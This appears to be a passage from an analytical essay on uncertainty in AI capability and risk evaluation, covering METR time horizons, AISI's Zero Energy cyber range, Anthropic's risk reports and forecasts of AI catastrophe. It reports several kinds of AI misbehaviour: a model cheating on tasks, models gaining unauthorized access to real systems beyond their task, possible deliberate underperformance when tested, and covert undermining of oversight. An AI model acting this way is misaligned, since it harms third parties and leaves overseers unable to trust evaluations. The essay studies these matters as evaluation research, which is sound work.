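*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared such models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the layers gave biased estimates, which can make two AI models look different when they are not. The US standards agency NIST found that well-specified models of this general type estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but require more assumptions about the data.

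Many evaluators do much less than this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no uncertainty as part of the status quo. Even the best of these methods covers only the first two doubts in the table, because it relies on the results the testers collected, which include none from prompts and tools they never tried.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure of capability, the *time horizon*, shows how much a careful interval can leave out. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's results:

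P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model's chance of success on the curve is 50%.

METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits the curve to this new sample and repeats the process many times. The spread of the resulting horizons reflects both luck and the choice of tasks.

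| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs with cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

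In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR stressed that its time horizon estimates are imprecise and that the wide error bars it publishes should be taken seriously. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model had come close to solving the whole suite, which contains few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a human. More runs on the shorter tasks would hardly narrow the interval.

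The three rows for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same data, which METR published in June 2026. The model often cheated, and METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. Counting it as success moves the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours. The interval therefore doesn't include uncertainty about how to treat the cheating. METR said it was especially uncertain about this measurement.

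METR lists other limits that its intervals do not cover. Its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

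The human times are uncertain too, though METR's calculation treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty and found that the intervals widened by only 14%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The estimated pace of progress changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore more reliable for judging how fast models are improving than for judging whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold.

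The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

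### When the test setup holds a model back

Changes in elicitation can move a score by much more than its error bar. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that tests reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI's own harness let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and condensed the history when it grew too long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

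Running the old harness a thousand more times would only have given a very precise estimate of the lower score. The games and the model were the same, so the main problem was that the testers didn't know how to use the model well, rather than luck or the choice of tasks.

Limits on computing power can have the same effect. Testers cap the time, money or tokens that a model can use on each attempt, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. According to AISI, these caps used to matter little because models soon stopped making progress, but standard setups may now underestimate what models can do in cyberattacks. A model may also deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

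### From "did not succeed" to "cannot"

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in some earlier simulations, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

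Chance explains very little of this difference. By the same reasoning as the bound for clean tests, 12 successes in 12 attempts rule out a success rate below about 78% at 95% confidence, and 12 failures would rule out a rate above about 22%. But all these attempts are on one network, so Q is 1. If the model's success rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of its estimated success rate across networks in general is at least 0.4, however many runs AISI makes.

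A single all-or-nothing task can also exaggerate the difference between two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but far smaller than the difference between always solving a task and never solving it. Irregular had also found in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover and exploit serious unknown flaws in real systems, though it struggled against hardened targets. GPT-5.6 Sol's record on Zero Energy fits that weakness and does not show that the model is harmless.

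A test can give the wrong impression if its runs are stopped too early. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median as 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, none of the 12 would have succeeded. A safety case could then have correctly stated that the model failed in all 12 attempts, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not compromise the network. The bound of 22% would have held only for attempts of up to five hours.

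Nobody has shown whether a longer run or a better setup would have changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The later models' successes do not settle this, because those are different models. Their successes do show that the network could be broken into, which rules out one explanation for the earlier failures.

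Several claims of increasing strength are easy to confuse here.

| Claim about GPT-5.6 Sol | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It failed every attempt in AISI's setup | The record of the runs |
| Its success rate in that setup is low | Enough independent attempts |
| It would fail in any setup that an attacker could afford | Serious attempts to improve the setup, with little or no gain |
| It could not break into real companies' networks | The same for many kinds of network, with realistic defenses |

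An argument from inability needs at least the third claim, and more attempts in the same setup provide almost no evidence for it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that some affordable setup would let the model succeed, and a separate team spends a month looking for one. If the team would find a working setup 70% of the time when one exists, and it finds none, the evaluator should lower the 30% to about 11%, using the same calculation as for an inspection that finds no hidden trigger. As with planted triggers, the evaluator could estimate the 70% by giving the team other models that someone has trained to hide a known skill. The result would also go out of date quickly, since attackers can use tools and prompting methods that appear after the test.

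### Between the simulation and a real network

A setup error also makes the successes harder to interpret. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz, a fault in the network's router let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside. The models still had no passwords, but they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This weakens the evidence that the two Astra models could have got in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same error, its failure is slightly stronger evidence of weakness, because it failed despite the extra access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

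The attack was also easier than it might be in practice because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and no security team was watching the network. But the network also lacked some things that could have helped an attacker, such as real users to trick and the old, neglected systems that companies accumulate. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test revealed.

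The harm also depends on how often attackers would get past the safeguards and how often defenders would stop them. If a live security team would stop somewhere between 10% and 90% of attacks like these, and nobody knows the true figure, then a success rate of at least 78% in the simulation means that an attack on a defended network could have anywhere from about an 8% to a 90% chance of succeeding. A hundred more runs on Zero Energy, all successful, would raise the lower figure only to about 10%. The money for those runs would be better spent on putting a security team on the simulated network.

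## How developers' published safety arguments state their confidence

A capability test is only one part of the case for releasing a model. The developer also has to consider what the model tends to do, how well the safeguards work and what could happen if they fail, and then say how much risk remains. Anthropic has published a series of such assessments, and it states its overall conclusions in words rather than probabilities.

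The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covered four threats, and its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* covered a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The August 2026 *Risk Report* covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

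| Date | Threat | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by the model | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by the model | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
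| April 2026 | Harmful autonomous actions by Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Only the rating for new types of weapons states the size of the risk separately from the uncertainty about it. The April rating included an extra clause because the risk had risen but was still in the "very low" category.

Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were not arguing that Anthropic had reached a level of risk set in advance. In the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, the developer has to show that the risk is below one in ten million per year. Without such a limit, readers can't check whether a risk described as "very low" is low enough.

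Labels are also easy to get wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had rated the alignment risk "low," while a later section rated it "very low." Readers could not have told from the labels alone which rating was correct.

### The evidence behind "very low"

In the pilot, Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. They did not think these two general claims were enough on their own, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

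In April, Anthropic split the risk into two parts:

P(harm) = P(the model attempts it) × P(the attempt succeeds, given that it is made).

Evidence about the model's behavior and training bears on the first part, and evidence about monitoring and security bears on the second. Tests of the model's *covert capabilities*, its ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing, support both parts, although Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as often independent. If those tests are wrong, both probabilities are too low, as with the two monitors that shared an unknown miss rate.

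The strength of some of the other evidence was not measured. For example, Anthropic checked its training tasks for flaws that might reward bad behavior, but had not quantified how effective the checks were. They found many problems and missed others. Without knowing what share of problems the checks catch, a reader can't work out how much a clean result should lower the probability of a hidden one.

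Anthropic also cited experience with earlier models in support of a low rating. It reasoned that if Claude Opus 4.6 or its predecessors had been pursuing dangerous goals, someone would have seen warning signs. It gave this argument less weight than before because capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, quotes a stronger conclusion from the April update, that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk." Redwood summarizes the argument this way: the assessment would probably have detected consistent misalignment. That supports only a low probability of unknown propensities, but the quoted sentence rules them out. Redwood does not consider current assessments critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On that view,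 most of the confidence comes from this prior belief, as it did for the coding agent's first month of use.

The August report rates severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations as "very unlikely." It supports this rating with four weaker claims. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and separately based on the alignment assessment. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and again based on the details of the training process.

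Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an analyst initially estimates a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. A misaligned model has a one-in-three chance of passing each of three checks, and an aligned model always passes. If the checks are independent, passing all three lowers the analyst's estimate to about 0.9%. But if there is also a 20% chance that a misaligned model could conceal itself from every check, it would pass all three about 23% of the time, and the estimate would fall only to 5.4%.

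The first claim in the August report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is meant to show that this kind of concealment is improbable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic expects many of the other claims to fail if this one is false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence for it comes from tests, which a model may recognize as tests.

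### Why the August rating rose

Press accounts give different reasons for the change from "very low" to "low." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* attributes it to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also mentions the incidents, but says that Anthropic raised the rating "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence." It quotes the report's view that the stated arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'." According to the report's reasoning, as reproduced by thezvi, the arguments given imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rates it low out of caution because it has become more uncertain.

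These reasons are compatible, because the incidents were evidence about how far to trust the argument. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

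The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not yet know about this incident when it argued in April that dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 would have produced visible warning signs. The incident makes the absence of such signs weaker evidence against dangerous goals, though it does not show that the model had them. If a company would notice the signs of dangerous goals 95% of the time, seeing none divides the odds of such goals by 20, but if it would notice them only 70% of the time, the odds fall by a factor of about three.

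AISI reported another incident on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Given chance variation across so few runs, the true rate in that setup could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and the model's cyber safeguards were off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic published its assessment of these transcripts ten weeks after the August report. Some of the uncertainty behind the higher rating was therefore ignorance that the company could reduce by studying existing records.

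Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report's misalignment section, with access to internal messages and documents, and published the review. According to The Next Web, the review describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company." It also calls one part of the report more reassuring than the full record supports, a criticism Anthropic accepted as fair.

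A simpler reason to doubt that the arguments supported "very low" is that the August report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low," as thezvi notices. That risk is part of the total, so the total can't be smaller. Anthropic could reply that it uses "low" more loosely for a single claim than for the overall rating, but then readers need to know both meanings. thezvi knows of no strict definition of "very low," "low" or "medium," and would lean toward "medium" himself.

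### The chance that the argument is flawed

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include doubt about an argument in the risk itself. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The argument supplies only the first factor, P(X | A). If it puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the total is

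0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or a thousand times the figure that the argument gives. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would leave the total practically unchanged. A second argument would help much more. If it also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and its flaws had nothing to do with those of the first, both would be wrong only once in a million cases, and the total would fall to about two in a billion.

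Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the underlying theory, in the model of the problem and in the calculation. Their test case was the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not destroy the Earth. The conclusion of a flawed argument may still be true, but the reader has to judge the risk from whatever else is known about it. P(X | not A) represents the risk judged this way.

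Someone has to estimate P(not A) and P(X | not A), usually with little data, and those estimates could be flawed too. A skeptic can choose values that make any activity look dangerous. But an assessor who leaves out the second term is treating it as zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate.

The formula also shows what a label leaves out. If "very low" meant a risk below 10 in 100,000 and "low" covered the next range up, a rating could rise from "very low" to "low" in two ways.

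| | Original assessment | More dangerous model | Less certain argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the argument is sound | 1 in 100,000 | 45 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Risk if the argument is flawed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Total risk | 6 in 100,000 | 50 in 100,000 | 51 in 100,000 |
| Label | Very low | Low | Low |

The two "low" ratings call for different responses. If an outside review that would catch a serious flaw 80% of the time finds none, the total risk falls from 51 to about 11 in 100,000 for the less certain argument, but only from 50 to 46 for the more dangerous model. For that model, the developer should spend the money on better safeguards instead of a review.

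Anthropic's explanation of its August rating fits the right-hand column better than the middle one, though the models had also become more capable. The company could have made this clear by rating the risk and its confidence in the argument separately, as it had done in February for new types of weapons.

### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a failure in the safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that block answers that could help someone build such a weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

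Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

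Because the check covered every message, its result hardly depends on chance in sampling. The main uncertainty is how much harmful content Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate this by planting known examples of such content. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

Although the gap had probably done no harm, Anthropic raised its February rating for this threat from "very low" to "low" because it concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. This is a case of completeness uncertainty. The February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so more testing of the classifiers elsewhere would not have corrected the omission.

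The revision also gives readers a crude track record. Anthropic gave four ratings in February and within six months had revised at least one upward because of an omission. A reader who initially considered every revision rate equally likely, and counted one revision in four, would expect about a third of later ratings to need a similar correction. Four related ratings are a very small sample, and the company may now search more thoroughly for omissions. But making no allowance for omissions amounts to assuming a rate of zero, which is inconsistent with the revision that has already occurred.

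### What METR's reviews added

METR has reviewed parts of every risk report in the series except the April update for Mythos Preview, and it often judges a conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other material. Bowman and colleagues report that both METR and an internal team endorsed the rating but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

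In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR likewise accepted the rating but judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR's confidence rested partly on the model's record in public use, so a flaw in Anthropic's argument would not have removed all the support for the rating.

METR was much more critical of the February report's section on automated research and development. The risk is that AI could speed up technical progress, including progress in AI itself, beyond what people can manage. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low," but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It found significant problems with the rigor of the overall argument and with how Anthropic had interpreted a survey on the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence.

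METR's criticism does not mean that the risk was high. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, it lowers P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, so the total risk depends more on what the risk would be if the argument is unsound. A reader who had reasons outside the report to think a catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely in early 2026 could still accept the label.

By August, this risk had become harder to measure. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. One newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. thezvi reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. That threshold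 is a judgment, and the error bars on the scores do not include uncertainty about where to set it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic in November that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had said that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

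A review's value also depends on the reviewers' access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. For the November review, METR had extensive non-public data and the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted information. If a developer can veto publication, the published reviews can look more favorable as a group than all the reviews written, even if no individual review is misleading.

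### Proposals for stating confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The method breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence. Assessors then search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and either resolve each one or record it as a remaining doubt. Barrett and colleagues also estimate the probability that each of the lowest-level claims is true, using a panel of language models that produce estimates, receive one another's reasoning and revise. This process is easier to repeat than a discussion among human experts.

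Putting numbers on confidence proved hard, though the attempt helped to improve the safety case. One difficulty is that assessors' confidence in each claim doesn't determine their confidence in the whole argument. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and assessors are 95% sure of each, their overall confidence could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. If the claims are independent, it is about 60%.

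Language models on a panel can also share mistakes, so ten panelists built on one model may be little more informative than one. A search for defeaters covers only the doubts that someone raises. In February, even a long list of possible faults in Anthropic's classifiers might have omitted the contractor platforms, where the classifiers weren't running.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the March 2026 critique of safety cases for frontier AI, proposes rebuilding them on established practice in safety engineering. In industries such as aviation, engineers normally identify hazards early in the design, trace each one to the measures that control it, and update the safety case for as long as the system is in use. A hazard list covering every way people can reach a model would have been more likely to include the contractor platforms than an analysis that began with the classifiers.

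Established safety-case practice has had its own failures, however. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the plane was already safe. The industries with the longest experience of safety cases also tend to work with designs that change slowly and components with known failure rates. Anthropic's four assessments, by contrast, came out within ten months and covered models that differed substantially in capability.

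A proposal from August 2026 is meant to let outsiders assess how well a developer understands its system. This addresses a weakness in the reports, since much of their confidence rests on staff's sense of how their models work. The coding agent's developer, for example, could be tested by having it predict in writing how the agent will behave in situations that an outside assessor chooses and keeps secret until the predictions are in. If the developer assigned 90% confidence to each of 200 predictions and only 120 came true, the assessor would have quantitative evidence for discounting the developer's other judgments.

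But a developer can predict common behavior well without understanding rare behavior. If the agent deletes customers' data once in a million runs, a developer who has no idea why could predict "no deletion" in all 200 situations and almost certainly be right every time. The assessor would learn more by altering copies of the agent without telling the developer how, giving some of them a rare fault, and then asking the developer which copies are faulty and what triggers the fault. Even then, the result would apply only to faults like the ones the assessor planted.

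## Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The coding agent's developer could in principle measure how often the agent does harm by running it enough times. An event such as AI systems permanently taking power from humanity has no measurable rate, because it has no precedent and could happen only once. People still give it probabilities, and a figure such as 5% can mean two things.

The probability in a forecast of AI catastrophe can be a degree of belief, which is what Kaplan and Garrick meant by the term. A forecaster who gives 5% should then regard odds of 19 to 1 against as fair. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defends such forecasts partly by arguing that people who try to influence the future are often betting on it, even if they never write down a number.

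The figure can also be an imagined frequency, the share of many worlds matching ours today that end in catastrophe. This probability has no single "true" value until someone says how closely the worlds must match. If they match in every detail, including the inner workings of each AI system, nearly all of them may end the same way, and the share will be close to 0 or 1. If they match only in what people now know, the share could be anywhere in between.

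We will learn little from the outcome about whether 5% was a good estimate, since a 5% forecast is compatible with either result. Forecasters can at least test the parts of such an estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model predicting that AI will raise the damage from cyberattacks tenfold. If consistent yearly figures show no effect, the modelers should review their assumptions.

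### Three doubts in one number

A headline probability can combine chance in how events unfold, ignorance of the quantities in a model, and disagreement over which model is right. Suppose an analyst considers two accounts of how AI might go wrong. In the gradual account, failures grow slowly and people mostly correct them. The chance of catastrophe is then 1% or 3%, depending on how well the corrections work. In the abrupt account, AI research automates itself and leaves little time to react, so the chance is 20% or 40%. The analyst gives the gradual account a 75% probability and considers the two values within each account equally likely. The headline figure is

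0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%.

Learning how well corrections work in the gradual account would move the 9% estimate only to 8.25% or 9.75%, while learning which account is right would move it to 2% or 30%. Someone who knew both would still face a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 40%. The 9% estimate alone does not show which of these uncertainties matters most.

Disagreements about AI risk often concern the risk model itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the risk to humanity over the next century. Averaging their answers might give a view that none of them held. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that people dispute both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of the main quantities. Most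 analyses leave this uncertainty implicit by describing several scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

### Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith breaks his forecast of one type of catastrophe into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gives each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand strategy | 65% | 65% |
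| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
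| The loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He had always called the figures unstable. Entering low and high values for every claim gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

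The third claim is largely about technology, so researchers could learn whether it is true. The fourth and fifth depend more on how governments and companies react, which involves more chance. Ignorance about the first claim can shrink over time. Anyone who now regards such systems as certain can replace the first claim's 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9% if the other figures stay the same.

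Carlsmith also lists ways a chain of claims can mislead. People may not fully imagine the earlier claims being true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may be reluctant to give any claim a probability near 100%, in which case each extra step lowers the result. A catastrophe of this type could also happen without all six claims being true, so the product is a lower bound. As a check, he reduced the argument to three claims, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had grown used to thinking in six steps, and he did not think the check protected much against bias.

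### Replacing each number with a range

Carlsmith multiplies single figures, one for each step. The best-known attempt to replace these figures with distributions uses a method from the search for extraterrestrial life. Many people find it puzzling that we see no other civilizations, given the number of stars in the galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the puzzle to estimates that multiply single best guesses.

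In their toy example, the chance of a civilization arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of it being empty would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range and repeats this many times, 21% of the galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilizations, because a few draws with high factors produce far more than 100, while many draws include one or two factors so small that there are probably none.

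*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, applied this idea to Carlsmith's argument. Bates surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents estimated the probability of each of the six steps from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe caused by an AI out of human control. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers.

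About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, based on the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, Bates converted each probability to odds, averaged their logarithms and converted the result back to a probability. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that the risk was almost a tenth of what most experts believed.

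The same answers give very different totals when combined in other ways.

| How the answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply the steps | 18.7% |
| Simple average for each step, then multiply the steps | 9.7% |
| Shuffled answers, simple average of the 5,000 products | 9.7% |
| Shuffled answers, geometric mean of odds of the products | 1.6% |
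| Each person's own answers multiplied, simple average | about 17% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied, geometric mean of odds | about 2.3% |

### Does the spread lower the risk?

Critics of the essay replied that the simple average is the right one to use for a single decision. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, which you think equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so you should bet as if it were 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down.

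Bates's own results have the same problem. If 5% of the possibilities carry a risk of at least 50%, they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, which is more than 1.6%.

The Fermi example works because it concerns whether any of 100 billion stars has a civilization, and all the stars share the same unknown factors. A shared unknown makes it more likely that nothing happens at all, as it does over months of running one AI system. Bates's model has only one event. The chance of a single event equals the average of its possible chances, so more uncertainty around the same average cannot lower it. The simulation's simple average therefore matches the 9.7% that can be found without a simulation, by averaging each step's answers and multiplying the averages.

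Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool forecasts, that a simple average is also defensible, and that the distribution matters more than any summary of it. One critic accepted the geometric mean, but only for combining several people's answers to one question. The critic argued that once a decision-maker has settled on a distribution of beliefs, they should bet according to its simple average. I find no answer to that argument in Bates's replies, so the 1.6% should not be used as the risk in a decision.

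### What the spread between people measures

Another objection is that 42 people's answers do not form a distribution over one unknown quantity. Someone may answer 50% because they expect the outcome to depend on something like a coin toss. Someone else may answer 50% because they think the problem is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk. The survey records the same number for both, although the second person knows far less about the risk. Answers can also differ because of how people read the questions, and Bates acknowledged that respondents had understood "alignment" in different ways.

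Sandberg and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they sampled from published estimates, but they also estimated the uncertainty directly from what scientists know about each factor. Bates had no comparable evidence for AI and conceded that the results depend on how well the survey represents reality. Bates defended the method by showing that estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers produced a similar pattern, and that the pattern vanished when the inputs varied by only 1%. These checks show that the calculation works as intended, but they can't show that the spread of opinion matches what is unknown about the world.

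Shuffling also assumes that a forecaster's estimates for different steps are independent, but whatever makes someone pessimistic about one step may well make them pessimistic about the rest. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and a pessimist gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their estimates gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasters are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others.

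Bates found only modest correlations between the survey answers and thought that ignoring them might have cut the result by about half. The table above supports this, since keeping each person's answers together raises the simple average from 9.7% to about 17%. Bates considered an error of that size tolerable when the uncertainty spans powers of ten, but it is larger than the change that most new evidence about a single step would produce.

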